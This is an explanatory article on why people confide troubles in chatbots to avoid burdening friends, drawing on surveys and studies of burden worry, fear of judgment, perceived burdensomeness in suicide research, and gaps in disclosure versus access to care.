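# Why people confide in chatbots to avoid burdening their friends

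## Telling a chatbot instead of a friend

Many people tell a chatbot about troubles they keep from the people close to them, often because they don't want to burden a friend. For example, a woman whose father has just had a worrying scan might have two friends she trusts, either of whom would pick up the phone. But one has a newborn and the other is going through a divorce, and she feels that they have enough going on. Late one night, while planning the week's meals with ChatGPT, she types that her father may be ill and that she is frightened. A kind reply arrives within seconds and she feels a little better, and neither friend hears about the scan that week.

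The woman is fictional, but real users describe the same choice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes a respondent who talks to AI about being depressed: "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." In further written answers published by the center, another person can "cry to it instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family". A respondent with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide instead of worrying loved ones with them.

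All three have people they could tell. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that it is now too narrow to see chatbot companionship as early research did, as a substitute for human company among lonely or isolated users. Some users do fit that description, but many say they are trying to spare other people. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 62.4% said they had not wanted to burden or worry someone, while 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to.

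Figures for young people support the same conclusion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had an AI companion. These shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of the sample must have had both, which is most of those with an AI companion.

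### What the terms cover

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings they would not otherwise know. The woman discloses her father's scan and her fear.

Emotional support is help with the feelings that a trouble brings, such as comfort, reassurance, or a calmer way of looking at the situation. A list of questions for her father's doctor would be help with the trouble itself. Disclosure and support often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A man who asks for a cover letter and mentions that his last employer fired him has disclosed something without asking for comfort. Someone else may ask for encouragement before an exam and reveal almost nothing.

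An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use to search, write, plan and code. Developers did not originally design these systems to give emotional support, as *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out, but people use them for it. A companion app is a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend or partner, often with a persona that claims to have feelings. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes two examples, Replika and Character.AI, as platforms whose explicit purpose is to foster emotional intimacy.

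Survey language can blur the distinction between companion apps such as Replika and assistants such as ChatGPT. The Elon researchers call their respondents "AI companion users", but 83% of them had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Most of this confiding happens in assistants, or at least among people who also use assistants for other things.

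### How many people do it

The Elon survey is also the source of the widely quoted figure that 27% of US adult internet users have "significant emotional or social interactions" with systems like ChatGPT (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 2026). The screening question was too broad to show that these interactions were significant. According to *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,031 adult internet users between May 18 and 22, 2026. The 27% includes anyone who used chatbots at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was to amuse or entertain themselves.

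People could qualify by using AI only for entertainment, the most common of the seven uses. Of the 1,000 who qualified, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings and 20% when they were lonely.

A better estimate of how many people confide in AI is about 9% of online adults, since 32% of the 27% discuss their feelings with it. In response to a looser question, half of the group agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings", which is 13% or 14% of online adults. The Imagining the Digital Future Center also reports that, when asked directly, 39% of the group said they had told AI things they would not tell other people, or roughly one online adult in ten.

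Pew Research Center reached a similar figure by a different method. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, weighting the sample to represent all adults, including those who never use chatbots. One in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, that is about one user in five. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows the share falling sharply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over. Fewer people use chatbots for companionship, at 4% of all adults according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

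Other surveys report much larger numbers, mostly because they cover more kinds of use. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. The questionnaire defined use for emotional support and mental wellbeing as using AI for managing stress, processing emotions or personal reflection. On average, 28.9% had used AI this way, with 59% in the United Kingdom and around 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The national figures are rough because the participants came from a commercial panel that filled quotas. Many users were also trying it out of curiosity, which 44.9% gave as one of their purposes.

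For the United States, then, about one adult in ten is a reasonable figure for 2026, and about one in five among the young.

The share of chatbot conversations that involve confiding is lower than the share of people who confide. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, classified a large random sample of chats from March and April 2026. About 6% were from people asking what they should do in their own lives, and many of those questions concerned careers or money. Anthropic's earlier *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a narrower category, conversations with an emotional or psychological motive, and found 2.9%. These percentages are compatible with the surveys, because a person who writes code with Claude every day and confides in it once a month counts as a confider in a poll even though almost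 all of their conversations are about code.

Most of these people still value human company. When the Elon pollsters asked whether they would generally rather talk with AI or with friends and family, 59% chose friends and family, 27% valued both about equally, and 11% chose AI. Someone who generally prefers friends and family can still take a particular problem to ChatGPT.

### How the conversation starts

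The woman who told ChatGPT about her father had opened it to plan meals. Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI commonly starts this way, in the middle of a practical task. In their examples, a worker who wants help with a tense email complains about the colleague it is for, someone drafting an apology text admits to feeling guilty about a fight with a partner, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor's appointment reveals how anxious they are. The chatbot may respond to the feeling as well as the task, and the user may then say more. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one mentions something personal.

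People also confide in chatbots because friends aren't always available. A friend may be at work, asleep at half past eleven at night, or the person they quarrelled with. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* says that nobody can call a therapist in the middle of the night, but a chatbot will answer.

The direct evidence that practical use can lead to confiding comes mainly from people who became romantically attached to a chatbot. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that relationships began unintentionally more often than deliberately (10.2% against 6.5%), and that most of the unintentional ones grew out of productivity use. In the interviews for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), most participants had also started with work or creative projects before romantic feelings developed. Anthropic saw a milder version of this shift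 in its own logs, where long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. These findings show that the shift happens, but not how many ordinary confidences begin with a meal plan or an email, and "often" is probably as precise as anyone can be.

Some people weigh a friend against a chatbot and choose the chatbot to spare the friend, as did the respondent who did not want to bother her husband. Others may have told the chatbot before it occurred to them that they had a choice. If a researcher later asks why, they may say they wanted to spare a friend, even though that was not their motive at the time.

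### The argument for leaving it there

One view is that ChatGPT should reply to the woman with a warm acknowledgement and nothing more. It should not ask whether her friends know about the scan or suggest that she call one of them, because she had her reasons for not calling. The argument for this view has four premises, and each could be false.

1. People keep troubles from friends because telling would cost the friend something, and they are right about that cost. This fails if people hold back mainly for some other reason, such as fear that the friend will think less of them, or if friends mind hearing a trouble much less than people expect.

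2. A chatbot bears no such cost and asks for nothing back. This fails if the chatbot can be worse off for what it hears, or if it or the company behind it wants something in return, such as affection or more of the user's time.

3. So people tell it what they would otherwise hold back. This fails if people reveal no more to a chatbot than to a person, or if they tell it only what a friend would have heard anyway.

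4. Telling it does them good and takes nothing from their friendships. This fails if the relief does not last, or if confiding in the chatbot leads people to confide less in their friends.

The conclusion is that an assistant should take in the disclosure and leave it there.

The argument has considerable merit. If the premises hold, the woman gets some comfort, her friends get their sleep, and nobody is worse off. Accepting it also respects her judgment as an adult who knows her friends better than ChatGPT does.

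Whether the chatbot took anything from the woman's friends depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have lain awake and told no one, her message to ChatGPT took nothing from them, because they would never have heard about the scan. If she would have phoned one of them after two more bad nights, the chatbot replaced that call, and whether that was a loss depends on what the call would have done for the two of them. The message brings the same immediate relief either way, but it supports the argument in one case and undermines it in the other. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases with a survey that records only how people felt after a chat.

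It also matters whether she has judged her friend correctly. If the news really would be too much for her friend with the newborn, an assistant that doesn't question her decision is respecting a sound one. But the friend might be glad to know, and hurt to find out a month later, in which case the assistant would be leaving her mistake uncorrected.

The premises also don't establish the conclusion about what the chatbot should write back, because they concern only the effects of telling it something. Even if telling does the woman good, a reply that also asked whether anyone else knows might do her more good. A defender of the argument needs to add that anything beyond acknowledgement would be useless or harmful. That may be true, since a person who came to ChatGPT because she did not want to be a problem for anyone may stop typing if it starts by sending her to someone else. But this further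 claim about how people react needs its own evidence.

Finally, the premises leave out how serious the trouble is. The respondent with bipolar disorder talked to the chatbot about suicide and, like the woman in the example, did not tell loved ones because they would worry. Anyone who thinks an assistant should do more than acknowledge that disclosure already accepts that sparing other people worry is not always a sufficient reason to only acknowledge it.

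## What it means to worry about burdening someone

Burden worry is reluctance to tell someone about a trouble because hearing it would take their time or effort, or distress them. A person with this worry is trying to protect the listener. If the woman who told ChatGPT about her father's scan only wanted to spare her two friends, she would still have kept it from them had she been sure that neither would think less of her.

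Hearing about someone's troubles can upset the listener as well as take up their time. In *Seeking help for depression from family and friends*, Griffiths, Crisp and colleagues (2011) analysed written answers from 417 Australians who had turned to family or friends when they were depressed. Twenty of them mentioned harm to the people they told. Some had caused stress or worry, and others had seen relatives become frustrated at being unable to solve the problem. One wrote that listeners "can feel bad because they want to help".

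Worry about burdening someone can also be well founded. In the interviews for *Understanding Disclosure Decisions and Communication About HPV-Related Cancer* (2025), a woman with anal cancer said she had not told her parents because they were "very elderly and fragile" and she did not want to frighten them. Her brother had a serious infection after knee surgery at the same time, and the family kept that from the parents too. A knee infection isn't embarrassing, so this makes it more believable that she was sparing her parents fear, rather than hiding her cancer out of embarrassment that HPV is sexually transmitted.

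### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Most other reasons for keeping quiet concern the teller's own welfare. People who fear judgment hold back because the listener may think less of them. In *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) discuss a form of this fear called anticipated stigma, the expectation that others will judge, reject or devalue you. People who fear consequences worry about what the listener might do next, such as report them, call an ambulance or gossip. Shame is a painful feeling about the trouble itself, and a person can feel it when nobody else knows. Other people keep quiet because they have nobody to tell.

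One way to tell these apart is to imagine that a single obstacle has gone and ask whether the person would now speak.

| Reason for not telling | What the person thinks | Question that separates it from burden worry |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of judgment | "She will think less of me." | Would you tell if the friend were certain not to think less of you? |
| Fear of consequences | "She will tell someone, or do something about it." | Would you tell if the friend could neither repeat it nor act on it? |
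| Shame | "I can't bear to put this into words." | Could you write it down where nobody would ever read it? |
| Nobody to tell | "There is no one I could ask." | Can you name the person you are sparing? |

Someone whose only worry is burdening a friend would answer no, no, yes and yes to the first four questions. They would also answer yes if asked whether they would tell the friend if hearing it would not burden the friend at all.

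Fear of consequences is easy to overlook because the consequences are often small and domestic. *Mental health and quality of life following breast cancer diagnosis* (2024) found that patients in Nairobi generally told only family or trusted friends because they expected gossip in the community. Five of the Australians in the study by Griffiths and colleagues complained that a relative or friend had broken a confidence. Another had confided in a friend and colleague who used the information to get ahead at work. A promise of secrecy would have helped these people, but not the woman with the frail parents.

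The question about shame is less reliable than the others, because some people can calmly write something down and feel ashamed only when they imagine another person knowing it. Their shame is hard to separate from fear of judgment. One way to tell the two apart is for them to imagine telling someone whose good opinion they are already sure of. If that would still be painful, the problem is shame.

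Worrying about burdening someone requires a particular person to spare, but people can have this worry and also have nobody to tell, as at least a few respondents did in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. A man may want to spare his mother and also have no friend he trusts. Or he may go through everyone he knows, decide that each has too much to deal with, and conclude that he has nobody.

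People also keep quiet because they don't expect talking to help. *Survivors' experiences of informal social support in coping and recovering* (2022) is based on interviews with survivors of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, thirteen of whom described being reluctant to talk about it. Eleven did not want to burden or upset family and friends, three thought they wouldn't understand, and two found the subject too difficult or emotional. A friend who had been at the arena might understand and still be upset by hearing about it again.

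These distinctions affect how a friend can help. "I would never judge you" is a good reply to someone who fears judgment, but it won't reassure someone who thinks the news will keep the friend awake.

Choosing to confide in a chatbot doesn't reveal whether someone was worried about being judged or about burdening a friend, because talking to a chatbot avoids both. Chen and colleagues argue that chatbots mostly shield people from stigma, letting them avoid judgment without changing what anyone thinks of them. Something similar applies to worry about being a burden. People who confide in a chatbot avoid troubling their friends, but they don't find out whether their friends would have minded.

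### Mixed cases

Many people have more than one reason for not confiding in a friend. Suppose a man has told a friend about his divorce and then about losing his job. Now he can't sleep, and he says nothing because he doesn't want to be "the friend who always has problems". He might mean that his friend must be worn out by now, which is worry about being a burden. He might mean that his friend is starting to see him as a complainer, which is fear of judgment. Or he might fear that his friend will stop answering his calls, in which case he is trying to make sure he still has someone to turn to later.

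Two of the questions help show which worry kept him quiet. If he would tell his friend once he was certain of the friend's good opinion, but not just because the friend had plenty of energy, fear of judgment was holding him back. If either assurance would be enough, he kept quiet only because he had both worries. If he would need both assurances, either worry alone was enough to keep him quiet. Men in all three cases would tick a survey box marked "I didn't want to be a burden".

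Teenagers with chronic pain described this mixture in the focus groups for *If It Ever Really Hurts, I Try Not to Let Them Know* (2021). They expected that others would find it hard to hear about their pain and would stop supporting them over time. The researchers classed both expectations as "social burden". One 16-year-old expressed both shame and concern for the people around her when she said she was "probably ashamed" to mention a new pain, because "it's my problem and no one else should have to deal with it". Another 16-year-old seemed to worry mainly about her own standing, explaining that you can't complain all the time "because otherwise everyone gets pissed off at you".

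Researchers also have trouble classifying such answers. Griffiths and colleagues coded four people's feeling of being a burden as self-stigma, alongside embarrassment and shame, but coded seven people's mentions of a burden on family or friends as harm to others. They coded another respondent's expectation that friends would be "fed up" with the complaining as anticipated stigma, and acknowledged that it was somewhat ambiguous.

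A 37-year-old patient in the Nairobi study asked whom she could tell that she was thinking about death, since her family "will not take it well". She could have meant that they would be heartbroken or that they would be angry with her, and someone who wanted to help her would have to ask which.

### Perceived burdensomeness and the interpersonal theory of suicide

Suicide researchers use a similar term, perceived burdensomeness, for the much more dangerous belief that one is a liability and that others would be better off without one. The term is part of the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner presented in 2005. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) later set the theory out in more detail. To explain why most people who think about suicide never attempt it, the theory separates the desire to die from the capability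 to act on it, and it traces the desire to two states of mind.

Perceived burdensomeness has two parts. The first is a person's belief that they are so flawed that they are a liability to others. Van Orden and colleagues give the example "I make things worse for the people in my life". The second is self-hatred, which a person might express as "I hate myself" or "I am useless".

The other state is thwarted belongingness, an unmet need to belong. It consists of loneliness and a lack of relationships in which people care for each other. A person may therefore show this state by saying "I am not a support for others" as well as by saying that they have nobody to turn to.

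According to the theory, either state is enough to cause passive suicidal ideation, a desire for death. Active suicidal desire arises when someone is in both states and believes neither will change. The two often occur together, but a person can feel like a burden to people who plainly love them. Van Orden and colleagues imagine a prisoner whose wife and children visit every month. He enjoys the visits and feels cared about, yet believes the strain on his family is too great and that they would be better off if he were gone.

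Evidence for the theory is mixed, though perceived burdensomeness has held up better than the theory as a whole. A 2020 test, *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, followed 308 psychiatric inpatients for a year after a hospital stay for severe suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. The theory implies that the combination of burdensomeness, thwarted belongingness and capability should predict later attempts, but it did not. Burdensomeness alone did, with an odds ratio of 2.34, so the odds of an attempt more than doubled with each step up the scale used in the analysis. Köskün (2026), in *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk*, surveyed 340 mostly young adults in Turkey and also found that burdensomeness was associated with suicide risk, while thwarted belongingness was not, when the model included both. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study can't show which came first.

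### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure both states with the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire, which Van Orden, Cukrowicz and colleagues (2012) published as *INQ*. It has 15 statements, each beginning "These days". Respondents rate each one from 1 (not at all true for me) to 7 (very true for me) based on how they have been feeling recently.

Six statements measure perceived burdensomeness, with a total score from 6 to 42. They include "the people in my life would be better off if I were gone" and "I am a burden on society". The other nine measure thwarted belongingness, with a total score from 9 to 63. Three of these are negative, such as "I feel disconnected from other people". Six are positive, such as "other people care about me", and researchers reverse their ratings so that a higher total means less belonging.

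None of the six burdensomeness statements is about telling anyone anything. The woman with the worrying scan could rate all six "not at all true", get the lowest possible score, and still keep the news from both friends. Someone with a very high score could also talk about their troubles constantly.

A ten-item version comes closer to everyday language. One of its statements is "I feel like a burden on the people in my life", which someone with ordinary worries about burdening others might partly agree with. In *Prolonged Grief Symptoms among Suicide-Loss Survivors*, Levi-Belz and Ben-Yaish (2022) used this version with 152 Israelis who had lost someone to suicide. But they needed a separate questionnaire, with statements such as "I usually don't share issues that bother me", to find out whether participants talked about their distress.

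### How ordinary worry can become something worse

Someone who thinks "I don't want to worry her tonight" is concerned about telling one friend one piece of news on one evening, and can wait until the weekend or tell someone else. Waiting or choosing another listener would not solve the problem for someone who thinks "They would be better off without me," because that thought is about the person's whole existence and everyone in their life.

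The two thoughts also imply nearly opposite things about the friend's feelings. Someone who expects a friend to lose sleep over them believes the friend cares. Someone who expects others to be relieved by their absence either no longer believes that others care, or believes that caring about them does others more harm than losing them would. Van Orden and colleagues hold that such beliefs are misperceptions in the vast majority of cases, if not all, and that therapy can change them. Ordinary worry about burdening a friend is often accurate, at least about the distress of hearing the news. A new mother, for example, probably will sleep worse after a frightening phone call.

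Ordinary worry about burdening others isn't a sign of severe distress either. Among the Manchester survivors, six of the seven with mild scores on psychological measures described their own reluctance to talk, as did four of the five with severe scores. The sample is tiny, but people who were coping fairly well evidently held back too.

Van Orden and colleagues treat perceived burdensomeness as a matter of degree that varies over time and from one relationship to another. They propose that it becomes relevant to suicide when a person feels like a burden to every significant person in their life and feels some self-hatred about it. They acknowledge that this threshold is a hypothesis, and that an extreme sense of being a burden to one person might matter more.

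Their threshold suggests listening for signs that a worry about one friend has spread to everyone, that "I have a problem that would upset her" has turned into "I am the problem", or that the worry has started to seem permanent. *IHS Scale* (Tucker, Hagan and colleagues, 2017) provides a questionnaire on hopelessness about relationships, with statements such as "I will always fail the people in my life", which describes a permanent failing rather than a worry about tonight.

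One teenager's post in *Analyzing User-Generated Web-Based Posts of Adolescents’ Emotional, Behavioral, and Symptom Responses* (2023) falls between ordinary burden worry and perceived burdensomeness. The writer kept negative thoughts private so as not to "put too much strain" on other people, and reported that they no longer argued. The paper includes the post among those about hiding suicidal thoughts from friends. The concern for others is recognisable as ordinary burden worry, and silence did make the relationship easier. But friends who don't know about such thoughts can't help, and they can't contradict the belief that hearing about them would be too much. Silence may plausibly strengthen that belief, but a single post can't establish that it does. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years to see whether ordinary burden worry often develops into perceived burdensomeness.

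### Whom people would tell about suicidal thoughts

If people who feel like a burden are also less willing to talk about suicide, those at greater risk may be the hardest to help. *The role of perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness in suicide disclosure likelihood* (McBride, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) examined this link in 111 adults in San Diego. Participants were 55 years old on average, and 78% were women. All had a psychiatric diagnosis, most often major depression, and all said they could imagine having suicidal thoughts in the future. About 38% had experienced such thoughts in the past month.

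Participants named 530 people, nearly five each, whom they spent free time with, discussed personal matters with or considered friends. They rated how close they felt to each person, how satisfied they were with the relationship, how much they could count on that person for emotional and practical help, and how often they were in touch. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to talk to that person if they ever thought about suicide. The average was 3.7, just below the midpoint. Participants also completed the 15-item Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire.

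People with higher burdensomeness scores were less willing to tell, with a correlation of −0.36 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Thwarted belongingness had a stronger correlation, at −0.50. Depression could have produced both results, since depressed people may feel like a burden and also withdraw. When McBride and colleagues adjusted for depression, the correlations weakened to −0.25 and −0.43.

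People with better relationships were more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers then tested whether this was because they felt like less of a burden. At first, burdensomeness seemed to account for the links between willingness to tell and both relationship satisfaction and practical support, but it no longer did after the researchers adjusted for either depression or current suicidal thoughts. Thwarted belongingness, the feeling of not belonging, still accounted for the links with closeness, satisfaction and practical support after either adjustment. So in this sample, feeling that they don't belong is a better explanation than feeling like a burden for why people with weaker relationships would keep suicidal thoughts to themselves.

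Burdensomeness on its own still correlated with willingness to tell after the adjustment for depression, so it seems related to silence. McBride and colleagues suggest that it is hard to separate from depression because it involves a generally negative view of oneself. Because the data come from one point in time, they can't show whether feeling like less of a burden makes people more willing to tell someone, telling someone reduces the feeling, or both. The data also cover only what people expect they would do.

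The most informative result about burden worry in the ordinary sense comes from comparing the people each participant named. Participants were more willing to tell those they felt closer to and those who gave them more emotional support. Such news would presumably hurt close friends and relatives most, which suggests that the wish to spare others pain was not usually the strongest influence on whom participants were willing to tell.

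Participants may still have worried about burdening particular people. McBride and colleagues measured burdensomeness once for each participant, as a general belief about themselves, and did not ask how much the news would burden each of the 530 people named. A participant might have been willing to tell one sister but not another, equally close, who had just lost her job. To detect that, researchers would need to ask, for each listener, how much the participant expected the news to burden that person and how much of that person's respect they expected to lose.

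## How often people give burden as their reason

In a survey of 202 US adults by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI for emotional support was not wanting to burden or worry someone. The survey is the most direct evidence for the argument's first premise, that people keep troubles from friends because telling them would burden the friend. It shows that this concern is common among people with mental health problems who confide in AI. It is harder to say how often the concern is the main reason they don't tell a friend, because many of them had other reasons too.

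### How the survey worked

Varadarajan and colleagues began with Reddit so their questions would cover experiences people had already described in their own words. They collected about 3.3 million posts from 33 communities concerned with mental health, AI or both. A program compared each sentence with sample statements about AI use and about severe distress, and picked out 2,008 posts that seemed to mention both. The researchers read 230 posts closely to develop a codebook, a list of themes with rules for deciding which passages belong to each.

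The codebook grouped the wish not to burden others with loneliness, fear of judgment and distrust of other people under a single theme. One sample post, which the researchers reworded to protect the writer, combines two of these: "I am not feeling judged anymore. I won't burden anybody again." The coders also disagreed fairly often. When three of them coded the same 100 posts, their agreement was 0.56 for the broad themes and 0.48 for the narrower ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The posts therefore show that people mention burden, but not how often.

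The survey's participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In the past year, all had used a chatbot for emotional or mental health support and experienced at least one serious difficulty, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, a psychiatric emergency, or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. The survey listed the reasons separately, and participants selected all that applied to them. The list included the following:

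| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share who selected it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried that talking to someone would lead to judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
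| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Participants then chose the most important of the reasons they had selected. Burden was again the most common answer, but only 36 people (17.8%) chose it. Of the 126 people who had selected burden as a reason, the other 90 named a different main reason, said that no single reason stood out, or could not remember.

### A gap in telling or a gap in access

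A common explanation for confiding in chatbots is that people can't get help elsewhere. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots have come to serve as mental health care because of provider shortages, poor insurance, isolation and stigma. The researchers interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for support at least once a week, and asked some to keep diaries or join focus groups. One participant had stopped therapy partly because of the cost. Another could not afford $200, or even a reduced rate from the online therapy service BetterHelp.

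Of the 202 people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. At least 45 of the 126 who gave burden as a reason must have had someone they trusted, since only 81 people in the whole survey said they had no one. One participant, who was in therapy, turned to AI during panic attacks so as not to "be a burden to others".

Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that AI may fill a disclosure gap, not only an access gap. In a disclosure gap, help exists but the drawbacks of telling someone seem too great. The woman with the worrying scan is in this position, since either of her friends would answer if she called.

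Two studies with broader samples fit this interpretation. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a nationally representative survey, found that about one in five US adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Chatbot use was more likely among those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. One would expect the opposite if chatbots mainly served people who could not reach a professional. But young people with worse problems may be more likely to seek help wherever they can, including from doctors and chatbots.

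The other study, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026), recruited people from the general public who used chatbots for mental health support. About 42% were in psychological treatment and another 40% had been in the past. Of those in treatment, 64% had not told their therapist about their conversations with the chatbot, though they may have told the therapist about the problems they discussed with it.

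Access may still be an important reason, however. Nearly 95% of participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had been diagnosed by a health professional, so they had reached one at least once. People already in therapy also have less reason to say they can't afford it. Even so, almost a third gave cost as a reason. The figure might well be higher among people who have never seen a therapist.

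People who have a therapist may also need help between weekly appointments. More than half of the participants often turned to AI to get through a period of intense distress. In the written answers published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, one person tells AI about feelings "that can't wait for my therapist".

The list of reasons also favoured the disclosure explanation, as Varadarajan and colleagues partly acknowledge. It included four reasons concerning other people and only two concerning the cost or delay of professional help. Asked for their most important reason, 49.0% of participants named one of the four and 18.8% named one of the two. But two of the four were having no trusted person to talk to and having none available at that moment. Both describe a lack of help, and someone who selects either may be willing to talk to another person.

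Participants could select as many reasons as they liked, so it is fairer to compare the figures for single reasons. Participants chose burden twice as often as cost. Reluctance to confide is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than access for people who already have a therapist or a friend they trust. The survey does not establish this for people who have neither.

### What people are trying to spare others

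Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by "burden". Some think they could use up a friend's patience. A participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues took some things to a chatbot because friends and family "get fatigued, I guess, if you're always complaining". This person also wanted to enjoy time with friends instead of spending it venting, so sparing them was only part of the reason.

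Others feel guilty about taking up someone's attention. Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US adolescents aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves in the past month for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*. One said, "You can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying." The same teenager used AI when they wanted to talk to somebody but couldn't "bother them with minutiae". People may keep a problem from a friend because it is too heavy, such as a parent's illness, or because it seems too small to deserve the friend's time.

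This guilt can extend to professionals. In *Understanding University Students' Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps* (2026), students who knew that mental health services were overloaded felt guilty about using health workers' time. One liked that with AI "you don't feel like you're sort of wasting a GP's time". The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues worded the reason as burdening "another person", so some participants may have been thinking of a therapist or doctor. Some of those who thought their concern was not serious enough for professional help may also have felt guilty about taking up a professional's time.

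Some people feel they impose on others by seeking company as well as by sharing bad news, and talking to an AI can replace both. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. After talking to her AI, one woman felt that she had "got my socialization for the day" and did not have to feel she had bothered anybody.

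People can also confide in AI when they would otherwise tell nobody. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, a study of posts in 11 Reddit communities, describes people sharing their struggles without worrying about the consequences for their relationships. One user did not want to burden friends but found that keeping things private made them worse, so they turned to ChatGPT or Character.AI. If that account is accurate, the chatbot did not replace conversations with friends, because the user was not confiding in them anyway. The researchers reworded the posts to protect the writers, so little can be concluded from the exact phrasing.

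People can also worry about being a burden even if they believe nobody sees them as one. Another participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues was sure that loved ones never see a person as a burden, but added that "you still don't want to be a burden". Friends who said they didn't mind would only be repeating what this participant already believed.

### Sparing someone and avoiding judgment

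The high figure for burden could include several different worries. The survey combined burdening and worrying another person in one option. Both fit the definition of burden worry, since the same news can take up a listener's time and keep them awake. But someone who wanted to spare a tired friend for one evening could have selected the same option as someone who believed that everyone would be better off without them. About half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts or wishes in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that their question does not measure perceived burdensomeness.

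Some answers that sound like worry about being a burden also turn out to be about something else. Varadarajan and colleagues quote a participant who expected that turning to people would require being useful to them as "payment for their emotional support". They present this as a starker version of not wanting to be a burden, but the participant seems more concerned about what they would owe, which is closer to indebtedness. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* uses the idea of burden even more loosely. To illustrate AI as a listener that people can't burden, it quotes someone who had lost friends and had no one to talk to, which is a problem of isolation rather than worry about burdening others.

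Fear of judgment is the most important rival explanation, and many participants had both worries. Of the 202 participants, 126 selected burden and 107 selected judgment or misunderstanding, so at least 31 selected both. The published percentages don't give the exact overlap, and it could be as high as 107, which would mean that everyone who feared judgment also wanted to spare someone. Between 19 and 95 of the 126 people who selected burden therefore did not select judgment.

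Interviews suggest that the fear of burdening others overlaps substantially with other reasons. A 22-year-old woman in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025) used ChatGPT when she was depressed or suicidal and couldn't talk to anyone "without worrying them". In the same sentence, she said she didn't have to worry about someone judging her. A young person interviewed by Chen and Hiniker feared boring her friends and family by going on about her problems, and tried not to talk to them too much, "even though I probably should".

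Another woman in that study gave both reasons more explicitly. She hid her depression and anxiety from friends because she knew they preferred her cheerful, and because she thought it wrong to make anyone carry her negative emotions. The first reason is about how her friends see her and the second is about their welfare. If she believed they liked her just as much when she was sad, she might tell them, or she might still feel that telling them was unfair.

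People can also have different reasons for keeping the same trouble from different listeners. The Elon respondent with bipolar disorder didn't want loved ones to worry about their suicidal thoughts, but hid these thoughts from a therapist for fear of being forced into inpatient care. A participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues similarly feared going into hospital, because nobody would be there to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. In that case, sparing other people is hard to separate from fearing consequences, because the feared consequence would fall on the husband.

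### The effect of the question

The most common reason people give depends partly on what researchers ask. The Elon pollsters asked people to describe things they tell AI but would not tell other people. In the answers the center published, about fifteen people mention being judged and four mention bothering or worrying others. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, however, burden was somewhat more common than judgment.

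There are too few answers for a reliable comparison, and the way the center selected them would prevent one anyway. The question also prompts people to share secrets. They responded with sexual problems, debts, embarrassing symptoms and opinions they thought others would condemn, so judgment was an obvious concern. Someone who keeps quiet about a parent's scan this week might tell a friend next month, so they might not count it as something they wouldn't tell other people.

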